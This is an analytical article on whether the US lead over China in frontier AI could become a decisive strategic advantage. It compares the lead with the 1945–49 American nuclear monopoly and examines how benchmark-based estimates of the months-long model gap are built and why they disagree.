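# The US–China AI race and whether a leader could gain a decisive window of technological superiority

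## What the race is about and what a decisive lead would require

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence. The United States is ahead, by four to nine months according to most estimates. A lead here means the time the follower needs to match what the leader's frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, can do now. Some officials, executives and strategists believe that such a lead, or a somewhat longer one, could open a window, a period in which the leader holds an advantage that the follower has not yet matched or countered, and could settle their disputes on its own terms. Others think this is close to impossible between two states with nuclear weapons.

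The idea of a decisive lead in AI has had supporters in Washington since at least 2024, when a congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites that advice as typical of the view it opposes. In March 2025 Mitre, a vice president of the research organisation RAND, told a Senate subcommittee that AGI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon" and so bring a large first-mover advantage (*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, 2025). That July the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race".

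The question has become more pressing because AI now does part of the work of AI research. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing a growing share of the work of building better AI, which speeds up further progress. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) describes it as a spectrum from ordinary coding help to models that build their successors unaided. According to the paper, the far end is not yet possible but may be near. Policy camps disagree about whether reaching it would give the front-runner a decisive lead or whether the effects would spread out over years. The paper places the AI developer Anthropic and many China hawks in the first camp, and Jensen Huang, co-founder of the chip company Nvidia, in the second.

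Both companies have money at stake. Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, and Nvidia wants to sell chips in China. Other firms have also argued for a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

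### The contestants

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build the strongest American models, and Meta and xAI also compete. Their main Chinese counterparts are DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and ByteDance. Chinese developers have released many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, though several now withhold the weights of their best models.

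The US government mostly acts on these companies from outside. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls, which ban foreign sales of certain AI chips and the machines that make them, or require a licence for them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests American and Chinese models, and the Pentagon is a customer. The Chinese government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors and runs a national programme, AI+, to spread AI through the economy and the state.

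The two governments may have different goals. Dean Ball, who worked on the Action Plan, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons* that the American economy is a leveraged bet on ever larger models, while China favours robots and other AI-enabled hardware, cheap models that follow close behind the best, and quick adoption in factories. Ball doubted that Beijing was seriously pursuing AGI. That may be changing. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the two leaders, meeting in Washington in September 2026, agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents and, according to the White House, agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", though a shared term is weak evidence of a shared goal. They met again in Shenzhen in November and spoke warmly of stable ties, but *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026)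 listed AI chips and export controls among the matters they left unsettled.

### What goes into a frontier model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, the model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and a program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The program repeats this over trillions of words. In a later stage, the model attempts tasks such as writing code or solving math problems, and training reinforces the attempts that score well. Running the finished model for users takes additional computation.

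Developers train and run AI models using compute, the computing power supplied by specialised chips. Data provides the examples and tasks that models learn from. Algorithms determine how much ability a developer gets from each unit of compute, so a better training method has much the same effect as more chips. Talented researchers find better methods, usually by running many experiments, which also need chips.

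America's advantage in these ingredients is uneven. US firms control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about 10 per cent, according to Kahl's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026). In May 2025, the United States had 75 per cent of the performance of large chip clusters and China had 15 per cent, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*. The same report adds that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, although many of the best go to work in America. A country with a seventh of the leader's compute may still train one very good model, because a single training run uses only part of a country's chips, but it will have less left over for experiments and for serving users.

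A follower can also save effort through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chips are harder to copy than a model's outputs, so much of the argument over the American lead is about the chip supply chain.

That chain starts with design. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, while Google and Amazon design their own and Huawei is the main Chinese designer. Designers generally send their plans to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies; the most important is TSMC in Taiwan. The foundry prints the circuit onto silicon with light, a process called lithography. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print the coarser features and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finer ones. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and China cannot buy them. The finished processor then needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that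 supplies data fast enough to keep the processor working. HBM comes from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Finally, a data centre links thousands of these chips and supplies power and cooling.

Because the essential firms are in America or allied countries, Washington can restrict the supply chain at several points. Its rules rate a chip by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 8,000, and so does one that performs 500 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Controls on sales did not stop Chinese developers from renting the same chips in other countries, a gap that BIS moved to close in November 2026.

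Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for stricter controls and an end to distillation, which Anthropic thinks could extend the American lead to between 12 and 24 months. Its argument is that more compute allows more experiments, which yield better algorithms, and that models that do research will speed up this cycle, so an advantage in chips "compounds into algorithmic advantage". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), by the law professors Arbel and Tokson, describes evidence against this view. When OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, it kept its methods quiet. The release still showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson argue that the breakthrough moved the contest from chips, where America was strong, to algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate too.

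### Whether there is anything to win

Arbel and Tokson object to the word "race" because military AI is a continuing accumulation of capabilities with no last step, unlike the space race, which had a finish line on the Moon. Ball calls the metaphor "especially inapt" despite the title of the plan, and Anthropic, which considers staying ahead urgent, also says there is no line after which one side has conclusively won. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races, and a country could be ahead in one and behind in another. These include the races to innovate, to bring AI into national security organisations and to bring it into the economy.

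Arbel and Tokson concede that a country could "win" the AI race in a lasting sense if it used a temporary advantage to disable its competitor permanently, by conquest, by destroying its ability to do AI research, or by a threat of annihilation credible enough to force submission. They regard this as a war of domination and think politicians should call it one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise hold that the prospect of an advantage great enough to dominate everyone else is what would make AI development a race.

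The usual name for such a lead, a "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined it as technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination", meaning that the holder could impose its will on all rivals. Bostrom was thinking chiefly of a single AI project outgrowing the rest of the world. KatjaGrace (2014) summarises the reasoning in *Superintelligence 7*. Leading technical projects have often been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If progress accelerates steeply, a project that starts only slightly behind may be far less capable by the time the leader reaches superintelligence, which is AI vastly better than people at nearly everything.

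In a reply on the same page, the AI researcher Paul Christiano observed that new technologies usually spread before a small group can exploit them. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. This objection is much weaker for a superpower. A country with a quarter of the world's output would need only a threefold gain to match the rest of the world, if it kept the gain to itself.

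Later writers have defined the term more strictly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a definition that requires the holder to get its way "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. Under this definition, a temporary window is decisive only if the holder uses it to prevent the other side from ever catching up. The definition also requires more than the power to destroy a rival. The United States and Russia have each been able to devastate the other for decades, but neither can dictate the other's policy.

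Most of what people hope for or fear from an AI lead falls well short of a decisive one. A commercial advantage means better products and more revenue. A cyber advantage means finding software flaws that the other side has not found, and it shrinks as defenders repair them. A battlefield advantage could decide a campaign, over Taiwan for instance, and still leave the loser with its government and its nuclear missiles. Even the good outcome in Anthropic's *2028*, with America up to two years ahead, consists of rule-setting, safer networks, diplomatic leverage and a stronger deterrent, but not China's submission. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went much further in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He forecast that superintelligence would give a "decisive economic and military advantage". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025)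 quotes the same essay's claim that this advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents.

### Four conditions for a decisive window

A lead in AI can become decisive only if it is large, it lasts, its holder can turn it into usable power in time, and the rival can neither deny it nor deter its use.

The size of a lead depends on the speed of progress as well as the number of months. A six-month lead may separate two similar systems if progress is slow, but if progress is very fast it could separate a good research assistant from a system beyond any human researcher. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe AI progress as a ladder of capability levels. A decisive lead may require a gap of fifteen rungs, though advocates of racing tend to assume that at some point a single rung is enough to dominate everyone on the rung below. The case for a short decisive lead therefore depends heavily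 on recursive self-improvement, which would have to carry the leader up many rungs before the follower began the same climb.

How long a lead lasts depends on what it rests on. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that EUV lithography and stealth aircraft have given their owners leads of decades, because both rest on factories, capital and know-how that nobody can download. AI methods, by contrast, spread through papers, products and people who change jobs. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that the United States had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure but did not gain a durable lead in capability. Anthropic attributes the narrow gap to smuggled chips and distillation. If that is right, better enforcement could make the lead last longer.

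Turning a model into power also takes time, and the two sides may differ here. Anthropic asserts that a government could field a new capability in autonomous targeting or in finding software flaws within "weeks, not years". That is plausible for software but much less so for anything a factory has to build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on historical work suggesting that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the important weapons.

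How long the leader's forces hold an advantage depends on how quickly each side fields a capability, as well as on the leader's head start. If the leader reaches the capability *L* months before the follower and takes *a* months to field it, while the follower takes *b* months, the advantage lasts *L* + *b* − *a* months. With a seven-month lead, it lasts one month if the leader takes eighteen months to field the capability and the follower takes twelve, but thirteen months if those fielding times are reversed. The follower may also end the advantage early with a countermeasure that doesn't require an equal model, such as disconnecting a vulnerable network. The leader has to do whatever it intends to do with the advantage before it ends.

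A rival that is behind can still steal the leader's model or sabotage or bomb its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally stand at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the top level would stop the best-resourced state attackers. Above all, the rival can threaten to use its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, on the podcast 80,000 Hours, called nuclear deterrence "a key check" on even very powerful states. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large AI lead could remove that check by making a disarming first strike feasible. Patell and Guest doubt this, since the attacker would have to bring the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level. They add that a rival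 could be tempted into a preventive war merely by believing that its deterrent was in danger, so even a lead that isn't decisive can put the leader at risk.

The American nuclear monopoly of 1945–1949 is the nearest historical precedent and tests all four conditions. Comparisons of Chinese and American models bear on the size of the lead, while the chip trade and Huawei's attempt to make its own chips affect how long the lead can last. The scenario "AI 2027" and its critics disagree over whether a short lead could widen. Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds software flaws, offers a small test of whether a lead can be converted into usable power, and the Pentagon and the People's Liberation Army offer a larger one. China's nuclear forces bear on deterrence, and MAIM, a proposal to sabotage a rival's AI projects, bears on denial. Anthropic's 2026 proposals to lengthen the American lead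 and then slow down require a lead long enough to give some of it up.

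## The American nuclear monopoly of 1945–1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and remained the only country with one until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. That lead of 49 months was more than five times the highest common estimate of the American lead in AI. The bomb destroyed two cities in August 1945, and the war had devastated the Soviet Union. Yet the Soviet Union made few concessions in those four years, and the United States neither attacked it nor gave it an ultimatum.

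### The bombs and the aircraft

Very few people knew how many bombs the United States had. In 1949 Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put the weapons under civilian control, complained that the public could not tell whether the country had five, fifty or five hundred, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010). The Department of Energy's *Drawing Back the Curtain of Secrecy* (1999) gives the figures. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb exploded with a little over a hundredth of that force.

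| Year | US bombs | Combined yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35.25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 49.95 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 72.80 |

The early figures overstate the usable arsenal because they count bombs stored in pieces. *The Sandia Pioneers* (Abrahamson, 2002) explains why nobody could keep one ready for use. "To put it bluntly," said Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, "we had lousy bombs." The standard bomb, Fat Man, had a ball of plutonium at its centre, surrounded by 64 blocks of high explosive that squeezed the plutonium until a chain reaction began. The plutonium gave off enough heat to soften the explosive, so the crew had to insert it last. The batteries took a day to charge and needed recharging after three days. The part that supplied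 the first neutrons contained polonium, which loses half its radioactivity in about four months.

Most of the scientists who knew how to assemble atomic bombs went home after the war. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, had to train army engineers to replace them. In November 1947 a team flew the parts of six bombs from New Mexico to an airfield in Utah, taking a roundabout route to imitate a flight to a foreign base, and assembled them. One of the bombs, without its plutonium, went off correctly over a test range. More than two years after Hiroshima, this was the first time the armed forces had shown that they could assemble atomic bombs at short notice away from home.

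Aircraft that could carry atomic bombs were also scarce. In May 1946 only the 509th Composite Group could deliver them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Strategic Air Command*. At the start of 1948 the Air Force had 32 B-29s modified for the task, and that January the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered that 225 bombers be converted. A B-29 could not fly from the United States to a Soviet target and back, so an attack also depended on bases in other countries. Someone in the room recalled that President Truman "looked grim and gray" when he learned the true state of the stockpile in 1947.

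### What the planners expected from an attack

Weeks after Hiroshima, the Air Force asked Groves for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466, which Groves thought excessive. Abrahamson reports that by 1947 the estimated number needed to defeat the Soviet Union was about 400, which the stockpile did not reach until 1951. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* recounts that the first outline plan, Pincher, contained no detailed target analysis because planners had too little intelligence on the Soviet Union.

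The best evidence of the monopoly's value in a war is a secret study from its last months. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) assessed a plan to strike 70 Soviet cities in about 30 days. It made the generous assumption, on the Joint Chiefs' instructions, that every bomb would reach its target. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people, injure another 4 million and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, with oil refining hit hardest. It predicted that the Soviet government would survive and that most of its people would become more willing to fight. The Red Army could still advance quickly into Western Europe and the Middle East, though fuel shortages would slow it later.

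Each service had budgets at stake, but the committee had two officers from each, and an Air Force general led it. Harmon and colleagues considered early use of the bomb a very great advantage in any war with the Soviet Union, because nothing else could do so much damage so fast, but they doubted that it could win the war alone. The plan that the Joint Chiefs approved that December reflected the same view. The historian Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that under this plan the Western allies would lose most of Europe, hold Britain and North Africa, and fight their way back in campaigns like those of 1944–45.

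### Forecasts, spies and the Soviet test

American analysts expected the monopoly to last much longer than it did. In July 1948 the director of the CIA told Truman that the Soviets would most probably test a bomb in mid-1953, and that mid-1950 was only a remote possibility. According to Burr (2009), who edited the declassified records, analysts repeated the 1953 date on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviets had tested their first bomb. By then an American weather plane had picked up debris from the test over the North Pacific, and Truman announced the test on 23 September.

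Stalin ordered a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima, but Holloway notes that the first Soviet test, in 1949, came twenty months after the target date the Soviet government had set in 1946. Anyone in Washington who had wanted to act just before the monopoly ended would have picked the wrong year. One 1948 plan, Bushwacker, imagined a war in 1952 against a Soviet Union that still had no bomb.

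Espionage partly explains the surprise. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos as part of the British team, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, a young physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, passed on information from the same laboratory. The first Soviet bomb closely followed the American design. Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviets "a year or two", so without spies the monopoly might have lasted five or six years. The stolen designs did not provide uranium, reactors or plutonium, which then limited how fast the Soviets could build more bombs. They did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until November 1949, or for a third until the end of December.

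For that reason the American advantage outlasted the monopoly. The Soviet Union had only a handful of usable bombs at the end of 1951 and began to make them in quantity in 1953. The formula *L* + *b* − *a* gives a rough estimate of how long the advantage lasted. The American head start (*L*) was 49 months. If fielding the bomb means having the 400 that planners wanted, the United States took about 71 months from its first test (*a*), and the Soviets needed at least 40 months from theirs to begin quantity production (*b*). By this estimate, the United States had at least 18 months of usable superiority, from the middle of 1951 to 1953, all after the monopoly ended. The period may have been longer, because the 400 was a guess and the Soviets were still far behind in 1953.

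The two countries then raced to build the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off a much larger fusion explosion, and this time the American lead was shorter. The United States tested its first in November 1952, with a yield of 10 megatons. The Soviets tested a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* quotes the CIA's historians, who describe this as "a scant nine months" later. Holloway classes that weapon as an intermediate type and dates the first true Soviet equivalent to November 1955. The gap was therefore nine months or three years, depending on what counts as the same capability, and comparisons of AI models face the same difficulty.

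### What the monopoly bought

The nuclear monopoly did not loosen the Soviet hold on Eastern Europe, where communist parties took full control of Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia while only the United States had the bomb. American diplomats had hoped the bomb would make Stalin easier to deal with, but at the first foreign ministers' meeting after the war, in London in September 1945, the Soviet side was more stubborn than before. Stalin called this policy "tenacity and steadfastness". Holloway attributes it to Soviet fear that any concession would look like weakness and invite more pressure.

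The monopoly also did not prevent the Berlin blockade. In June 1948 the Soviets cut the land routes to the western half of the city, and the Western powers supplied it by air for almost a year until Stalin gave up. In July 1948 Truman sent B-29s to Europe to signal that the United States might defend Western Europe with atomic weapons, though the planes were not equipped to carry them. The Soviets never attacked the transport aircraft, perhaps partly because they feared the bomb, but they also did not want a large war of any kind.

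The gains were real but mostly defensive. In Holloway's account, the bomb made the Soviets both more cautious and less willing to compromise, and it gave the Americans the confidence to promise to defend Western Europe in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. Later political science research fits this pattern. In *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined about 200 threats meant to make another state change course, and found that nuclear-armed states got their way no more often than others. Their data cannot include concessions that a weaker state makes before anyone threatens it, so the bomb may have achieved somewhat more than they found.

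Historians disagree about how much the end of the monopoly mattered. Burr writes that the Soviet bomb emboldened Stalin to back North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. Holloway gives more weight to the communist victory in China, because the Soviet arsenal was still tiny when Stalin made the decision.

### The case for striking first

Some people wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s that the West should threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic weapons. The United States had proposed such control at the United Nations in 1946, but the talks failed. Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition in Britain, said in October 1948 that the Western nations should state their demands before the Soviets had the bomb.

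According to the historian Gentile, the idea of preventive war was widespread in the American armed forces, but leaders hinted at it more often than they argued for it because striking first went against an American ideal. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war to compel peace, and the government disowned his remarks. Days later the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week. A review roundtable from H-Diplo/ISSF notes that the historian Marc Trachtenberg thinks the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger than many scholars have supposed.

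The US government considered a surprise atomic attack on the Soviet Union and rejected it. NSC 68, a policy paper written after the Soviet atomic test, concluded in April 1950 that an atomic attack would probably not make the Kremlin surrender, that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Eurasia, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. The Soviet Union could have retaliated by invading Western Europe, where military planners had estimated that the Red Army could reach the Rhine within a day.

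Which of these reasons mattered most is relevant to AI. If the United States held back only because it had too few bombs, a leader with a more usable advantage might not hold back. The Korean War offers a partial test, because from 1951 to 1953 the United States had enough bombs and Truman still did not seriously consider using them there. Holloway lists several reasons: a lack of good targets, the risk of a wider war, strong opposition from allies, and Truman's reluctance to use such a terrible weapon again. So a shortage of bombs was not the only restraint. But the Soviets had a few bombs of their own by then, and Europe was still exposed, so the case cannot show that moral and political objections would have been enough alone.

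### How far the comparison with AI holds

The main reason to expect more from a lead in AI than from the nuclear monopoly is that AI models can be copied quickly. The United States needed six years to build 400 bombs, whereas a developer can copy a finished model in minutes and run as many copies as its chips allow. For purely software work, such as finding flaws in a rival's networks, this would remove most of the delay that kept the United States from exploiting its nuclear monopoly. The main constraint would then be the supply of chips, as it was the supply of plutonium in the 1940s, and the United States has far more chips than China.

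Copying also helps the follower. Fuchs's information saved the Soviets a year or two, but they still had to build an entire industry. Someone who stole a frontier model's parameters would have the finished product and could run it immediately on whatever chips they had. Theft could therefore end an AI lead in a day, although the leader could still run more copies.

The bomb was also a single weapon with an unmistakable effect. AI is a general technology, closer to electricity or computing, and much of its military value depends on aircraft, sensors and trained people that improve slowly. But a long lead in AI could be more dangerous than the bomb monopoly, which could not have stopped the Red Army from reaching the Rhine in 1949. AI might improve many capabilities together, including the means of finding and destroying a rival's missiles.

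The most fundamental difference is that owning atomic bombs did not help anyone invent better ones. The Soviets could spend four years reproducing a 1945 design and still catch up. With strong recursive self-improvement, the leader's progress would keep accelerating, and a lead of a few months could be a greater advantage than the 49-month American monopoly was. The nuclear case can neither support nor refute this, because it involved no such feedback.

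If China fell behind in AI, it would be better placed to deter an attack than the Soviet Union was during the American nuclear monopoly. The Soviet Union had no atomic weapons for those four years and still deterred an attack, largely because its army threatened Western Europe. China already has nuclear missiles that can reach American cities.

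## DeepSeek to Kimi K3: how far behind Chinese models are

Estimates made in 2026 put Chinese AI models anywhere from six weeks to eleven months behind American ones. Some of that spread reflects real changes in the gap, which shifts whenever either side releases a model, but most of it comes from differences in how the gap is measured. As with the hydrogen bomb, the answer depends on what counts as the same capability. The AI gap is also harder to measure because outsiders usually cannot test models that companies have not released.

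### Four releases that changed the estimates

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, some experts put the American lead at three years or more, according to Chow's *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026). That view ended in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, four months after OpenAI released o1. American technology stocks lost $1 trillion in value, Gul writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026). By May 2025, Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) put the lag at three to six months.

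R1 caused more panic than its practical use justified. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, but that the best Chinese models of mid-2026 can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue.

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, with 1.6 trillion parameters and a price no more than a quarter of its American competitors'. Markets hardly reacted. Chris McGuire, who wants tighter export controls, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) that the model was evidence that the American lead was holding and the controls were working. DeepSeek acknowledged in its technical paper that V4 trailed the best models by about three to six months.

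Moonshot's Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, reversed opinion about the gap in July. Moonshot published its results on 35 tests. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to a count by the blogger scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that K3 scored 57 on the testing company Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of useful work, against 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios's headline, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), was typical of that week, and Chow wrote that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks.

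K3 is also better evidence of lasting strength than R1 was. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* attributes R1's success to DeepSeek turning to reasoning models before many American companies did. Moonshot got close to the frontier by improving all the usual parts of model development at once, including data, algorithms and training tasks. That is easier to repeat than a well-timed change of direction.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. It scored 55 on a newer version of the Intelligence Index, three points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Schock's *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (2026). Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. The gap looks smaller just after a Chinese release and larger just after an American one.

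### How testers turn scores into months

CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It borrowed its method from school examinations. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates the ability of every student and the difficulty of every question together. A model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

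*p* = σ(θ − δ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

If a model's capability, θ, equals a task's difficulty, δ, the model succeeds half the time. The odds of success, *p* / (1 − *p*), equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their capabilities.

CAISI reports capability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each plus or minus 28. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 12.5 times V4 Pro's.

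How much that matters in practice depends on how hard the task is. If V4 Pro solves a type of task 10 per cent of the time, the statistical model predicts that GPT-5.5 will solve it 58 per cent of the time. The prediction rises to 93 per cent for tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time, and to 99 per cent for those it solves 90 per cent of the time. An easy test can therefore hide a large difference. On one set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100, but on PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite software in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78.

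CAISI estimated the gap in months by looking for an older American model at V4 Pro's level. The closest was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before V4 Pro.

The research organisation Epoch AI also finds V4 Pro about level with GPT-5, using a different collection of tests. Its Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale, where GPT-5 is fixed at 150 and V4 Pro scores 149.2. Epoch's agreement with CAISI is reassuring because CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer.

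Epoch AI has also measured the lag over a longer period, from 2023 to late 2025. For each day, it took the best Chinese model and found the last date on which the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. The longest was for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

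### Why the estimates disagree

Epoch AI later calculated that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were only four months behind the best closed ones from January to May 2026. Over the same period, the open models were on average 8 points behind on the index. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so an 8-point gap should correspond to about seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9).

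Most of the difference comes from a lenient matching rule. Epoch recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the test results, and counts an open model as having caught up if the model comes out ahead in as few as 5 per cent of the recalculations. Uncertainty about the scores therefore shortens the measured lag. If the open model's central score has to be higher, the lag grows to six months.

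Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, shows how much this matters. It scored 151.0, above the 150.3 of GPT-5 Pro, an American model then six months old, but below the 153.1 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then five months old. The margins of error for K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlap, so a lenient rule may count them as equal. Four months is best read as the shortest lag the scores do not rule out, and six or seven months as the better central estimate.

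Faster progress also means that a lead of the same length in months is a larger lead in capability. Before reasoning models, the frontier rose by 6 points a year, so a seven-month lead amounted to 3.5 points. At 14 points a year, the same lead amounts to about 8. Where America's lead has stayed the same in months, it has therefore more than doubled in capability.

The choice of tests has an even larger effect. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with models two months old, not eight. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and two of them, PortBench and a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, used non-public tasks. Developers can train towards public tests, and Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, perhaps because open-model developers do more of this. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online tracker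 by yaroslavvb, puts V4 Pro only 2.2 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index. Chinese developers have improved fastest on that index, which gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, according to scaling01.

Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, showed in June that a single index can be misleading. A straight line through the lags on the Artificial Analysis index reached zero on 3 December 2026, but across 18 tests, Dborin found that the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, the projected date of parity, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind.

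The gap looks smallest when expressed as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent in 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence found 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, gave about 3 per cent in October. Such figures depend on where the scale starts. K3 scored 157.3 on Epoch's index when the best American model had 162.5, a gap of 3 per cent. Subtracting 100 from every score would turn that into 8 per cent without changing anything about the models. The same 5.2 points correspond to a lag of about four and a half months.

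These comparisons all leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's employees could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, as scaling01 points out. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, but scaling01 guesses that American companies spend about a month longer on safety testing. If so, comparing only public models understates the American lead.

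Most published figures also measure the backward lag, which is the age of the American model that the Chinese one has just matched. A window of superiority depends instead on the forward lag, which is how long China will take to match today's American models. The two would be equal if both sides improved steadily at the same rate, but they differ when the leader makes a sudden jump or the two sides improve at different speeds. For K3, scaling01 calculated a backward lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's index. Extending the Chinese trend to the estimated score of Mythos Preview gave a forward lag of 11 months, or a little under nine using the separate trends of Moonshot and its competitor Z.ai. The forward lags are extrapolated from a few data points, and the 11-month figure could plausibly be anything from nearly 9 to more than 14.

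Estimates still differed in autumn 2026. In late November, Ahmed wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (2026) that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which favours open models, had put them about 4.4 months behind, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. For hacking alone, the British government's testers at UK AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

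| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | V4 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 |
| Raschka | K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 3 |
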